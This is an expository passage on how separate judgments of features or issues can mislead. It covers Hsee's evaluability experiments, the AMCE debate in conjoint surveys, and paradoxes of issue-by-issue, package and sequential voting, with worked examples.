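People can also misjudge a feature because they have nothing to compare it with. Bateman (2007) discusses an example from the psychologist Christopher Hsee, in which people price two second-hand music dictionaries, a like-new one with 10,000 entries and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. In Hsee's experiment, people who saw only one dictionary offered about $24 for the first or $20 for the second. People who saw both offered $19 for the first and $27 for the second.

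Hsee argues that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone can see that a torn cover is bad. In separate evaluation, where people see only one option, the cover therefore influences them more than it should. In joint evaluation, where they see both, they can compare the numbers of entries, which most people consider more important than the cover.

Separate evaluation can even make people value an option less when something of value is added to it. In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) asked people to price sets of dinnerware. One set had 24 intact pieces. The other had the same 24 plus 16 more, of which 7 were intact and 9 were broken. In separate evaluation, where each person saw only one set, people offered about $33 for the smaller set and $23 for the larger. In joint evaluation, where people saw both, they offered slightly more for the larger one.

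In another of Hsee's experiments, 83 students imagined receiving a present from a friend. Those who imagined a $45 scarf, from a shop where scarves cost up to $50, thought the friend more generous than those who imagined a $55 coat, from a shop where coats cost up to $500. They seem to have compared the present's price with the prices of similar items.

These reversals can occur without any interaction between features. Someone may always prefer more entries, whatever the cover is like, and still be unable to say how good 10,000 entries is. This matters for piecewise elicitation because a score for one feature depends on whether the person has a scale for judging it, and adding up such scores gives too much weight to the features that are easiest to judge.

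Joint evaluation can also mislead. In *Distinction Bias* (2004), Hsee and Jiao Zhang argue that comparing options can exaggerate differences that won't matter later. A shopper who sees two televisions side by side may pay extra for a slightly sharper picture, but will watch only one of them at home. Joint evaluation is therefore more useful for understanding what a number means than for predicting how much someone will enjoy the result.

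### Conjoint surveys and their averages

A conjoint survey uses joint evaluation. Respondents see two complete profiles, such as candidates with a listed party, gender, age and occupation, and choose one. The researcher randomizes the features and repeats the task with many pairs and many people. Respondents can account for every interaction among the listed features, so their answers are holistic judgments.

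The usual summary, however, is one number per feature. Jens Hainmueller, Daniel Hopkins and Teppei Yamamoto introduced it in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014) as the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. It is the change in the probability that people choose a profile when one feature changes from one value to another, averaged over respondents, the profile's other features and the rival profile:

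$$\text{AMCE} = E\left[\,P(\text{chosen} \mid x_j = 1, x_{-j}, x') - P(\text{chosen} \mid x_j = 0, x_{-j}, x')\,\right].$$

Here $x_j$ is the feature of interest, $x_{-j}$ is the profile's other features, and $x'$ is the rival profile. If the AMCE for women is 5 points, changing a candidate from a man to a woman raises the chance of being chosen by 5 percentage points on average. Researchers have also used AMCEs outside elections, including in the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car should spare.

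Scott Abramson, Korhan Koçak and Asya Magazinnik showed in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (2022) that the AMCE for women can be positive even when most people prefer men. Suppose five voters all prefer party A to party B. Three care mostly about party, and choose the man if both candidates are from the same party. The other two care mostly about gender and prefer a woman. The table gives the chance that each voter picks a candidate over a rival drawn at random from the four combinations of party and gender, with a coin toss if the two are identical.

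| Candidate | Each of the three party voters | Each of the two gender voters |
|---|---|---|
| Man, party A | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| Woman, party A | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| Man, party B | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Woman, party B | 12.5% | 62.5% |

Being a woman lowers a candidate's chance by 25 points with the three party voters and raises it by 50 points with the two gender voters. The average over all five is +5 points, although three prefer a man. The gender voters have more influence on the average because gender decides more of their choices. Everyone here has separable preferences, so averaging over people can produce this mismatch even when no features interact.

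Kirk Bansak and the three researchers who had introduced the AMCE replied in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* (2023). They argue that the AMCE measures something election researchers want to know, namely how a feature affects a candidate's expected vote share. This holds no matter how much voters disagree or how strongly features interact. In the example, women would win 52.5 percent of the vote on average and men 47.5 percent, a difference of 5 points.

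The reply is correct about vote shares, but a larger share doesn't always mean a better chance of winning, and a party choosing a candidate would want to know both. In the example, the three party voters are a majority and decide every election. A woman would beat a random rival 37.5 percent of the time and a man would do so 62.5 percent of the time, so being a woman raises a candidate's expected vote share but lowers their chance of winning.

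Flavien Ganter's *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments* (2023) takes a position between the two. Ganter accepts the AMCE as a measure of what causes people to choose a profile, but considers it unsuitable for describing what they prefer. One reason is that it includes comparisons in which both profiles have the same value of the feature, which can't be used to tell which value people like better. He proposes a different average for describing preferences.

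Interactions add a further difficulty because they make an AMCE depend on how often the survey shows each value of the other features. Most surveys show these values equally often. For the resident who wanted either the pool or the court but not both, the pool's average effect on utility would be positive in such a survey, but negative if more than 80 percent of the profiles included a court. In *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (2022), Brandon de la Cuesta, Naoki Egami and Kosuke Imai found that real estimates can also change substantially when the profiles reflect the combinations that occur in the world. They recommend choosing the mix of profiles to suit the research question.

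Researchers can also estimate interactions directly, for example by reporting the effect of gender separately for each party. They can do this with the answers they already have, but each estimate then rests on fewer answers. A survey with ten yes/no features has ten average effects and 45 interactions between pairs, and it needs many more respondents to measure the interactions as precisely as the average effects.

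## Paradoxes of voting issue by issue

A referendum with several propositions produces a separate result for each one, just as a conjoint survey reports a separate average for each feature. Together, these results form the issue-by-issue majority. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) showed that this can be a combination nobody voted for.

Three voters are enough to produce the paradox. Write Y for yes and N for no, and suppose they vote YYN, YNY and NYY on three propositions. Each proposition gets two yes votes and one no vote, so all three pass, although nobody voted YYY. Several other combinations also got no votes, so YYY only ties for last place. In a preprint of the paper, Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker constructed an example with 13 voters in which the winner is the *only* combination without a vote. Rewritten for propositions, the ballots are:

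| Ballot | YYY | YYN | YNY | NYY | YNN | NYN | NNY | NNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The first proposition fails by 7 votes to 6 and the other two pass by 7 votes to 6, so the result is NYY.

With only two propositions, the winning combination can't get the fewest votes, but it can come third among the four possible combinations. This happened in the US House of Representatives in 1993 with President Clinton's budget and NAFTA, a trade agreement with Canada and Mexico. Both passed, but only 18 percent of members voted for both, while 36 percent voted only for NAFTA and 32 percent only for the budget. No Republicans voted for the budget, but three-quarters of them voted for NAFTA, and most Democrats didn't.

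### Direct and indirect support

A combination can win without any votes of its own because ballots that agree with it in part also help it. Brams and colleagues measure these two kinds of support separately. For YYY, they first compare the number of ballots for each combination, written $n(\cdot)$, with the number for its opposite:

$$n_0 = n(YYY) - n(NNN), \quad n_1 = n(YYN) - n(NNY),$$
$$n_2 = n(YNY) - n(NYN), \quad n_3 = n(NYY) - n(YNN).$$

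The total support for YYY is then

$$Q(YYY) = 3n_0 + (n_1 + n_2 + n_3).$$

The first term is direct support for YYY, and the bracket is indirect support. A YYY ballot counts three times as much as a YYN ballot because it helps YYY on all three propositions, while a YYN ballot helps on two and hurts on one.

The issue-by-issue majority always has the highest total. The yes side's lead is $n_0+n_1+n_2-n_3$ on the first proposition, $n_0+n_1-n_2+n_3$ on the second and $n_0-n_1+n_2+n_3$ on the third, and these leads add up to $Q(YYY)$. The total for any other combination is the sum of the same three numbers, with the sign reversed wherever that combination has a no. The sum is largest when every number in it is positive, which happens when the combination takes the winning side on every proposition.

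In the 13-voter example, NYY has direct support of −3, because nobody voted for it and one person voted for its opposite. Its indirect support is 6, so its total is 3. YYY got three votes, but its total is only 1.

The totals are the same if each ballot gives 3 points to the combination marked on it, 1 point to each that differs from it on one proposition, −1 to each that differs on two, and −3 to the opposite combination. Counting issue by issue therefore treats every voter as if they had an additive utility with equal weight on each proposition.

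### The Los Angeles ballots

Brams and colleagues looked for the paradox in the ballots that about 1.8 million Los Angeles County voters cast on 28 statewide propositions in November 1990. In the county, 11 propositions passed and 17 failed, and no ballot matched all 28 results.

As they point out, this is not very surprising, because there are so many combinations of 28 yeses and noes that over 99 percent of them must have received no votes. Also, between 7 and 16 percent of voters abstained on each proposition, and anyone who abstained even once couldn't match the full result. The most common ballots were all abstentions (1.75 percent) and all noes (1.72 percent).

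Three related propositions on the environment provide a better test, since they allow only eight combinations. Brams (1995), in *Approval Voting on Bills and Propositions*, describes them. Proposition 130 would have banned clear-cutting and borrowed $742 million to buy redwood forests, Proposition 148 would have borrowed $340 million for water projects, and Proposition 149 would have borrowed $437 million for parks, museums and similar facilities. In Los Angeles County, the first passed by 49 to 44 percent, the second failed by 44 to 42 percent, and the third passed by 46 to 42 percent. The winning combination was therefore YNY, which came fifth among the eight:

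| Combination | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| YYY | 25.7% |
| NNN | 25.3% |
| YNN | 7.8% |
| NYY | 7.7% |
| YNY (winner) | 5.9% |

Brams questions the legitimacy of this result and thinks YYY or NNN might have won if people could have voted for whole combinations. He also takes the large number of people who voted the same way on all three as evidence that they saw the propositions as related.

But the same pattern could come from disagreement between people who favor spending on the environment and people who oppose it, even if nobody's view of one proposition depended on the others. The ballots also don't include second choices. If preferences were separable, a majority of the people who voted on Proposition 148 would prefer YNY to YYY, because a majority voted against it. So YNY could be a popular compromise even though few people voted for that exact combination.

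### The same ballots with different preferences

The first three ballots, YYN, YNY and NYY, could also come from voters who are happy with the result. Suppose each voter gets 1 point for every proposition decided the way they voted. YYY then gives everyone 2 points out of 3. It is also the Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other outcome in a majority vote between the two (though some voters are indifferent in some of these votes). So the paradox of multiple elections can occur even when preferences are separable, and in that case it can be harmless.

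When preferences are non-separable, voting issue by issue can produce the outcome that every voter ranks last. In an example from *Trouble in Direct Democracy*, three roommates vote on whether to buy a grill, a foosball table and faster internet. They like all three ideas, but each secretly believes they can't afford everything. Each roommate's favorite outcome is a different pair of purchases, and all of them rank buying everything last, below buying nothing. Each purchase still gets two votes out of three, so they buy everything.

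For the vote on the pool and the tennis court, Xia, Lang and Ying suppose in *Sequential voting rules and multiple elections paradoxes* that each of the five voters votes for the projects included in their favorite outcome. Two vote for only the pool, two for only the court and one for both, so both projects pass by 3 votes to 2. Four of the five voters rank building both last, so it is a Condorcet loser, meaning that it would lose a majority vote against any other outcome.

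Xia and colleagues question the assumption about how people vote, calling it optimistic. They describe a voter who most wants propositions A, B and C all to pass, but who opposes A unless B and C both pass. Such a voter would have to be very optimistic to vote for A. In the pool example, if each voter instead assumed that the other project would pass, four would vote no on both and the town would build nothing. Those four prefer building nothing to having both projects.

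In *A Problem with Referendums*, Lacy and Niou (2000) showed that when some voters have non-separable preferences, majority voting on each issue can fail to choose a Condorcet winner. It can even choose a Condorcet loser, or an outcome that every voter ranks last. They also report a real case of one such paradox from an internet vote.

If there are only two propositions and an odd number of voters, the result can't be everyone's last choice. A majority supports the result on each proposition, and any two majorities share at least one voter, so somebody gets exactly what they voted for. But that voter may be the only one satisfied. *Trouble in Direct Democracy* describes a college vote on doubling the price of parking permits and building a garage. Suppose 101 students most want only the price increase, 101 most want only the garage, and all 202 think doing nothing would be worst. One more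 student opposes both. Each proposal fails by 102 votes to 101, and the college does nothing.

These examples are invented, but Hodge and Schwallier (2006), in *How Does Separability Affect The Desirability Of Referendum Election Outcomes?*, found that highly undesirable outcomes also occur in electorates generated at random by computer. The problem is therefore not limited to specially constructed cases, although random rankings are probably non-separable far more often than real ones.

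### What separability guarantees

If all voters have separable preferences over yes/no issues and a Condorcet winner exists, it is the issue-by-issue majority outcome. Suppose instead that a Condorcet winner went against the majority on some issue. That majority would prefer the outcome that differs only on that issue, because their preference on it doesn't depend on the other decisions. The supposed winner would lose to that outcome, so it could not be a Condorcet winner.

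The guarantee requires every voter to have separable preferences. An example based on one in *Trouble in Direct Democracy* has 201 voters, of whom 200 have separable preferences:

| Rank | 100 voters | 100 voters | 1 voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | YN | NY | YY |
| 2nd | NN | NN | NN |
| 3rd | YY | YY | YN |
| 4th | NY | YN | NY |

The last voter wants the two propositions to have the same result. Both pass by 101 votes to 100, but 200 of the 201 voters would rather neither had passed. NN also beats YN and NY by a single vote, so it is the Condorcet winner, but issue-by-issue voting doesn't select it. One voter can have this effect only when the votes are extremely close.

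The guarantee also requires each issue to have only two options. With three candidates for an office, one can win with less than half the votes. Benoît and Kornhauser (2009), in *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral*, give an example with two offices and three candidates for each, in which every voter has separable preferences. The winning candidates form a pair that every voter ranks seventh of the nine possible pairs, even though another pair is a Condorcet winner.

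### Majorities that lose on most issues

Often there is no Condorcet winner to find. In 1976, the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe described how following the majority on every issue can leave a majority of voters on the losing side most of the time. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, illustrate this with five voters:

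| Voter | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issues won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | 1 |
| 2 | no | yes | no | 1 |
| 3 | no | no | yes | 1 |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| **Result** | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** | |

Yes wins each issue by 3 votes to 2, but the first three voters each lose on two of the three issues. If the issues matter equally to them, all three would prefer the exact opposite of the result, so NNN would beat YYY by 3 votes to 2. This is Anscombe's paradox. In the more general Ostrogorski's paradox, the issue-by-issue majority loses to some other outcome, which needn't be its exact opposite. Everyone in the example has additive utility, so the paradox doesn't depend on interactions between issues.

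Only the issue-by-issue majority outcome could be a Condorcet winner, so this group doesn't have one. Starting from NNN, a majority would vote to change the first issue to yes, then the second, then the third. A majority would then vote to go back to NNN. In each of the first three votes, voters 4 and 5 win because a different voter joins them, who gains from that change but loses from the other two.

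Cycles like this are closely related to the paradox of multiple elections. Brams and colleagues give the example of the Wilmot Proviso, an 1846 proposal to ban slavery in any land the United States acquired from Mexico. The House of Representatives could approve $2 million for negotiations with the ban, approve the money without it, or do nothing. According to a later reconstruction of members' preferences, a majority preferred the money with the ban to the money without it (by 93 to 79), and the money without the ban to doing nothing (by about three to one). But a majority also preferred doing nothing to the money with the ban (by 107 to 65). If each comparison counts as an issue, the winning answers form a cycle, so no member with a consistent ranking could have given all three.

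### Results that everyone would reverse

Even when everyone has separable preferences, separate votes can produce a result that everyone likes less than some alternative. Benoît and Kornhauser describe an election for sheriff, judge and fire chief, with candidates A and B for each office. The first voter wants B for sheriff, the second wants B for judge, the third wants B for fire chief, and each wants A for the other two offices. The three A candidates win by 2 votes to 1, so each voter gets the candidate they want for two of the three offices.

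Now suppose each voter cares most about the one office where they lost. If that office is worth 3 points to them and the others 1 point each, they get 2 points from the three A candidates but would get 3 from the three B candidates, so every voter would rather reverse the whole result. The ballots have the same pattern as YYN, YNY and NYY, where the majority result was the Condorcet winner when every issue had equal weight.

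In *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting* (2003), Özkal-Sanver and Sanver proved that, with separable preferences, a voting rule avoids this kind of failure if and only if its result always matches at least one voter's complete ballot. If the result matches a voter's ballot, no alternative can be better for everyone, because that voter already has their favorite outcome. If it matches no ballot, every voter has lost on at least one proposal, and each might care so much about that proposal that they would prefer the opposite result on every proposal.

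A dictatorship is safe because the result always matches the dictator's ballot. But Özkal-Sanver and Sanver proved that when there are at least three proposals or an even number of voters, no rule that treats all voters alike and decides each proposal by the same method is safe. With two proposals and an odd number of voters, majority voting is the only safe rule of this type.

Benoît and Kornhauser's theorem also covers rules that give some voters more power or use different methods for different offices. If there are at least three offices, or two offices with at least three candidates for one of them, only a dictatorship can guarantee that no other result would be better for everyone.

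Part of their proof uses the fact that a rule may require more support for one office than for another. For example, suppose a town needs a simple majority to build a pool and a two-thirds majority to build a tennis court. If 60 percent of voters want both and 40 percent want neither, the town builds only the pool. But if the 60 percent care more about the court and the 40 percent object more to the pool, each side has won the vote that matters less to it, and everyone would prefer the court alone.

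How much this matters in a large election is less clear. Benoît and Kornhauser concede that with thousands or millions of voters, almost any outcome will be somebody's favorite, so a result that is worse for everyone is unlikely. The 28 propositions in Los Angeles are an exception, since no ballot matched the result. The ballots don't rule out that everyone who voted on all 28 would have preferred the opposite result on every one, although nobody would expect that. The more practical concern is that the ballots don't show what matters most to each voter, so a result could be worse for 95 percent of them and you couldn't tell from the ballots.

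### Conditions that rule out the paradoxes

Some of these failures can't occur if voters agree about which issues matter. Benoît and Kornhauser cite their earlier result that voting office by office is efficient, meaning that no alternative is better for everyone, if all voters rank the offices in the same order of importance and care more about getting their favorite for one office than about all the less important offices combined. They consider this a very strong assumption. The outcome is also efficient if every voter gives all issues equal weight. Özkal-Sanver and Sanver note that the issue-by-issue majority minimizes the total number of disagreements between voters and the result. Any outcome that everyone preferred would have a smaller total, so there can't be one. But equal weights don't prevent Anscombe's paradox, as the five voters in the table show.

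Anscombe's paradox can't occur if the winning sides average at least three-quarters of the vote across the issues, a rule Carl Wagner proposed in 1983. Voters who would prefer the opposite of the result are on the winning side on fewer than half the issues. If they were a majority, they would pull the average below three-quarters even if everyone else were on the winning side every time. In the table, the average is 60 percent.

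Baharav and colleagues extended the rule to issues of unequal importance, even when voters disagree about which ones are important. They found that if the winning side has at least three-quarters of the vote on every issue, and all voters weight the issues the same way, Ostrogorski's paradox can't occur either. The issue-by-issue majority is then a Condorcet winner.

Closely divided votes can be safe too, if people's opinions have a certain structure. Baharav and colleagues study the single-switch condition, which holds if the issues can be put in a row, and some reworded to swap yes and no if necessary, so that each voter's yeses form an unbroken run starting from one end. For instance, the issues might run from left-wing to right-wing proposals, with left-wing voters supporting the first few and right-wing voters the last few. When the condition holds and the weights are the same for everyone,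 the issue-by-issue majority is a Condorcet winner.

A computer can check this condition in time proportional to the number of voters times the number of issues. But the condition is so strict that the first four voters in the table alone violate it, and the chance that random opinions satisfy it approaches zero as the numbers of voters and issues grow. Without such a structure, finding out whether a Condorcet winner exists is co-NP-hard, so no known method is always fast. This holds even with equal weights and an odd number of voters, when there is only one possible candidate to check. Baharav and colleagues see this as an advantage, because opponents of the result will also struggle to find an alternative that would beat it.

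When the issue-by-issue majority is subject to Anscombe's paradox, a group may still be able to keep part of it. If all voters weight the issues the same way, some outcome always agrees with the issue-by-issue majority on more than half of the total weight and has at least as many supporters as opponents. This guarantee does not hold when voters weight the issues differently. Even with only two different sets of weights, every outcome with at least as many supporters as opponents can be very far from the issue-by-issue majority.

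The single-switch condition can also fail to help when weights differ. The ballots for sheriff, judge and fire chief satisfy it, yet all three voters could prefer to reverse the result. The roommates' ballots also satisfy it, since rewording the second proposal as "don't buy the foosball table" produces the required pattern. But the condition only concerns the ballots, and the theorem assumes separable preferences, so it doesn't protect the three roommates, who can't afford everything they voted for.

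## Voting in sequence and voting on packages

The roommates could avoid buying everything if they voted on complete shopping lists, or if they settled the grill first and heard the result before voting on anything else. Most proposed remedies for voting on related issues are versions of these two ideas. The vote on the pool and the tennis court is a convenient test for them:

| Rank | Voters 1 and 2 | Voters 3 and 4 | Voter 5 |
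|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | pool alone | court alone | both |
| 2nd | court alone | pool alone | pool alone |
| 3rd | neither | neither | court alone |
| 4th | both | both | neither |

The pool alone is the Condorcet winner. It beats the court alone by 3 votes to 2, both projects by 4 to 1, and neither project by 5 to 0. Voting on each project separately selected both projects, which is the Condorcet loser.

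### Voting on complete packages

A package is a complete outcome offered to voters as a single option. Under plurality voting, each voter names one package and the one with the most votes wins. Here the pool alone and the court alone tie with two votes each. Under approval voting, voters mark every package they find acceptable. If all five voters approve their top two, the pool alone wins with 5 votes. Under the Borda count, voters rank the packages, and with four packages a first place earns 3 points, a second 2 and a third 1. The pool alone wins with 12 points, followed by the court alone with 11, neither with 4 and both with 3.

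All three methods avoid building both projects, but they become hard to use as issues are added. With plurality, the votes are spread over too many packages. Endriss (2024), in *Voting in Combinatorial Domains*, gives the example of 20 voters choosing at random among the 1,024 packages that ten yes/no issues produce. There is about an 83 percent chance that no package gets more than one vote, in which case the tie-breaking rule picks the winner.

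Real votes cluster more than random ones. Brams and colleagues recounted the Los Angeles ballots on the three environmental propositions by package. If a voter abstained on a proposition, they split that person's vote equally among the packages that fitted the voter's other answers. YYY came first with about 30 percent and NNN second with 28 percent. The official winner, YNY, got about 8 percent. This recount shows only which bloc was largest. More than two-thirds of the vote went to packages other than YYY, and the ballots don't show what those voters thought of it.

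Brams and colleagues prefer approval voting or the Borda count because these methods let voters express more about their preferences. A voter who dislikes half measures could approve both YYY and NNN, and a moderate environmentalist could approve every package with two yeses. They think ranking more than eight packages is probably too demanding, which limits the Borda count to three yes/no issues. Six issues give 64 packages, which a voter could rank in about $1.27 \times 10^{89}$ ways.

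One proposal for the 28 California propositions is to put related ones into about ten groups of two or three and let people vote on packages within each group. Eight groups of three and two groups of two would give voters 72 packages to consider. This works only if voters' preferences within one group don't depend on the results in another.

Another approach asks voters only for their favorite package but counts the ballots differently. Endriss describes the minimax rule, which picks the package that minimizes the largest number of disagreements with any single ballot. In the pool and court example, it picks both projects, since that package differs from every ballot on at most one project. Yet four of the five voters rank that package last. Counting disagreements treats a package close to a voter's favorite as nearly as good, which is often false when preferences are non-separable.

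### Who draws up the list

A town could keep the ballot manageable by offering only a few packages, but Endriss objects that this gives undue power to whoever chooses them. In the pool vote, for example, if the ballot offers only "court alone" and "both", voters choose the court alone by 4 votes to 1. If it offers only "neither" and "both", they choose "neither" by the same margin, although all five would rather have either project alone than neither. An official could get any of the other three packages by choosing which one to offer against "both".

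Brams and colleagues admit it is hard to find principles for grouping propositions into reasonable packages, but don't consider the problem insurmountable. Lang and Xia are more doubtful. They think packaging may be feasible when the issues fall into clearly independent groups, which they say is far from generally true.

### Voting in sequence

In sequential voting, the group decides one issue and announces the result before voting on the next. Suppose the town votes on the pool first, and each voter supports it if it is part of their favorite outcome. The pool passes 3 to 2. Now that the voters know there will be a pool, they reject the court 4 to 1, so the town builds only the pool.

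If the town votes on the court first, the court passes by 3 votes to 2 and the pool then fails by 4 to 1. The town gets the court alone, though a majority would rather have the pool alone. Whoever chooses the order therefore has some control over the result. In either order, the first four voters still have to vote on one project without knowing what will happen to the other.

Lang and Xia found that this difficulty disappears when the issues can be put in one order such that every voter's preference on each issue depends only on earlier issues. Voters' CP-nets can have different graphs and tables, but no arrow may point from a later issue to an earlier one. Each voter then has a definite preference on each issue when it comes to a vote, because the group has already decided every issue that preference depends on.

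For example, suppose a town must decide whether to build a new school and whether to repair the old one. Its 12 voters have rankings taken from an example by Xia and colleagues:

| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | both | repairs only | new school only | neither |
| 3 | new school only | both | repairs only | neither |
| 3 | repairs only | neither | both | new school only |
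| 2 | repairs only | neither | new school only | both |

Everyone can answer the question about the new school without knowing whether the old one will be repaired. The first seven voters want the new school and the other five don't, so it passes by 7 votes to 5. Without a new school, all 12 would want the repairs. But the five voters in the second and fourth rows don't want to repair the old school if there is a new one, so the repairs also pass by only 7 votes to 5. The town does both, which is also the Condorcet winner. If the town had started with the repairs, those five voters wouldn't have known how to answer.

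Suppose yes/no issues can be put in an order where no voter's preference on an issue depends on later issues. Sequential majority voting in that order always elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. The proof for separable preferences still works if it starts from the first issue on which the vote went against the Condorcet winner, because the majority's preference on that issue doesn't depend on later ones.

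The method also needs very few answers. A voter deciding 20 yes/no issues answers 20 questions, one row from each table of their CP-net, and never has to consider the rows that earlier results have ruled out.

The condition is weaker than separability but still demanding. With two yes/no issues voted on in a given order, 12 of the 24 possible rankings meet it, and 8 are separable. The condition fails if even one voter's preference on an earlier issue depends on the outcome of a later one.

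Suppose there are three voters. The first always wants the new school, and wants the old one repaired only if the new one isn't built. This voter therefore likes the new school alone best, then both projects, then the repairs alone, then neither. The second always wants the repairs, and wants a new school only if the old one isn't repaired. This voter likes the repairs alone best, then both projects, then the new school alone, then neither. The third opposes each project whether or not the other goes ahead.

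If the school comes first, the second voter has the deciding vote. If this voter expects the repairs to fail, they vote for the school. The first voter then no longer wants the repairs, so the repairs fail and the second voter gets their third choice. If the second voter had voted against the school, the first voter would have supported the repairs, and the second voter would have got their favorite outcome. Voting on the repairs first just puts the first voter in the same position.

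Lang and Xia propose grouping issues that depend on each other into a cluster and voting on the whole cluster at once. If twelve yes/no issues were split into four clusters of three, voters would consider 32 packages in total instead of 4,096. This is the same remedy as merging the features in a CP-net's cycle, and it has the same drawback when a cluster is large.

### Condorcet losers and vote trading

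Lacy and Niou found that even when no order suits everyone, sequential voting never elects a Condorcet loser or an outcome that everyone ranks last. Endriss gives a short proof for yes/no issues. When the group votes on the last issue, only two outcomes remain, and the winner beats the other by a majority, so it can't be a Condorcet loser.

The proof relies only on the last vote, so the guarantee becomes weaker as the number of issues grows. Lang and Xia give an example with three issues and 101 voters in which the sequential result would lose a majority vote to six of the other seven outcomes, and all the voters prefer four of those six to it.

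Lacy and Niou found that vote trading, in which voters agree to support each other on the issues that matter most to them, also guarantees that the result is not a Condorcet loser. A majority prefers some other outcome to a Condorcet loser, and that majority can decide every issue by voting together.

The vote for sheriff, judge and fire chief shows how a trade works. Each voter had 3 points at stake in the one office where they lost and 1 point in each of the others, so electing all three A candidates gave everyone 2 points. If the first voter supports B for judge in return for the second supporting B for sheriff, both get 4 points. The third voter, who wanted B only for fire chief, gets none.

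The trade also depends on trust. If the second voter keeps the promise but the first secretly votes for A as judge, the first voter gets all 5 points and the second gets 1. Legislators can watch each other vote, but citizens voting by secret ballot can't enforce such a deal.

### Voters who look ahead

So far, voters in a sequence have voted for what they want at each step. But a voter who knows the others' preferences may do better by considering how each result will affect later votes. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes* (Xia, Conitzer and Lang, 2011) studies what happens when everyone does this. Voters work out what will happen in the last vote after every possible set of earlier results, use that to decide how to vote on the issue before it, and so on back to the first.

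This helps with the pool and the court. If the court is voted on first, everyone can foresee that the pool will fail if the court passes and pass if the court fails. So the first vote is a choice between the court alone and the pool alone. Voter 5, who would most like both, votes against the court, and the pool alone wins by 3 votes to 2. It also wins if the pool is voted on first. In general, each vote becomes a choice between two complete outcomes, so a Condorcet winner, if there is one, wins in any order.

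Often there isn't one. In an example from Xia and colleagues, three residents vote on a pool and then on a court:

| Rank | Resident 1 | Resident 2 | Resident 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | both | pool alone | court alone |
| 2nd | court alone | both | neither |
| 3rd | pool alone | court alone | pool alone |
| 4th | neither | neither | both |

The order suits all three residents, since no one's preference on the pool depends on the court. If they vote sincerely, the pool passes and the court fails. But resident 1 can foresee that building the pool will turn a majority against the court. Despite wanting both projects and having separable preferences, resident 1 votes against the pool to get the court, and only the court is built.

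The residents can get the sincere result back by voting on the court first. Xia and colleagues prove that when an order suits everyone, strategic voters who take the issues in reverse reach the same result as sincere voters who take them in the original order.

The order in which issues are voted on can greatly affect the outcome. Four issues give 16 possible outcomes and 24 possible orders. For any number of voters from 158 up, some set of preferences makes each of the 16 outcomes win under at least one order.

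Xia and colleagues show that, with ten issues and at least 201 voters, the strategic result can also be one that no voter ranks higher than seventh from last among the 1,024 outcomes. All the voters prefer 969 other outcomes to it. It still wins because it only has to win ten majority votes, one for each issue, and the outcomes it faces in those votes can also be unpopular. Choosing the order of the issues at random doesn't reliably solve the problem, because some electorates get a result that everyone ranks among the last 12 whatever the order.

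Restrictions on preferences help to different degrees. For ten issues, the table shows how high the most satisfied voter is sure to rank the result, even in the worst case:

| Preferences | Voting | Place among 1,024 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Any | strategic | 7th from last |
| One order suits everyone | strategic | 10th from last or worse |
| One order suits everyone | sincere | between 32nd and 64th from last |
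| Separable | either | between 32nd and 64th from last |
| Lexicographic | either | 256th from the top |

Separable preferences guarantee little. Some voter must be on the winning side on at least five of the ten issues. That voter prefers the result to the 31 outcomes that reverse one or more of those five decisions and leave the other five unchanged, but may prefer every other outcome to the result.

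The last row requires lexicographic preferences, meaning that the issues can be put in a single order in which every voter cares more about each issue than about all the later ones combined. Conitzer and Xia, in *Paradoxes of Multiple Elections*, show that with such preferences and an odd number of voters, a Condorcet winner always exists and sequential voting elects it. On the first issue where the sequential result differs from another outcome, a majority preferred the winning decision. Later issues can't outweigh that one, so the same majority prefers the whole sequential result.

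Conitzer and Xia also compare sequential voting with the Borda count on complete packages. When preferences are lexicographic, the best package's Borda score is at most about one and a half times that of the sequential winner. This ratio can grow roughly with the square root of the number of packages if preferences are only separable.

These are worst cases, and they don't show how often such results occur. The strategic model also assumes that every voter knows every other voter's full ranking, which might be nearly true in a small committee but can't be true in a city.

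### Guessing when your vote will matter

In most referendums people vote on every issue at once and know little about each other's preferences. *Combinatorial Voting* (Ahn and Oliveros, 2010) models strategic voters in this situation. Each voter knows how much they value every package. They don't know other people's values, but they know how common each set of values is.

A vote on an issue affects the result only if the other votes on it are evenly split. So a voter deciding how to vote on proposition 1 should ask what will happen to proposition 2 *if the vote on proposition 1 is tied*. The answer can be very different from what the voter expects in general.

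In an example based on theirs, 98 percent of voters want both propositions to pass, but slightly prefer passing neither to passing just one. One percent want neither, and 1 percent want only proposition 1. If there are 1,001 voters and everyone votes for their favorite package, both propositions should pass easily.

A voter who wants both can change the result on proposition 1 only if the other 1,000 voters split 500 to 500. Only people who want neither vote against proposition 1, so in that case there must be 500 of them, far more than expected. Of the 500 who vote for it, about five probably want only proposition 1. That leaves about 495 votes for proposition 2, so it will fail. The voter who wants both would rather have neither than proposition 1 alone, and should therefore vote against proposition 1.

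In an equilibrium, no voter could do better by voting differently. Everyone who wants both propositions can reason this way, so voting for both isn't an equilibrium. Ahn and Oliveros show that in a large electorate of this kind, the only reasonable equilibrium is for these voters to reject both propositions, so neither passes even though 98 percent of voters want both. The Condorcet winner can therefore lose in every equilibrium, however many people vote.

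The mathematics is sound, but few people seem likely to vote this way. The voter is preparing for a tie in an election they expect to be a landslide, so their choice is very unlikely to affect the result. Ahn and Oliveros acknowledge that less sophisticated voters might behave differently.

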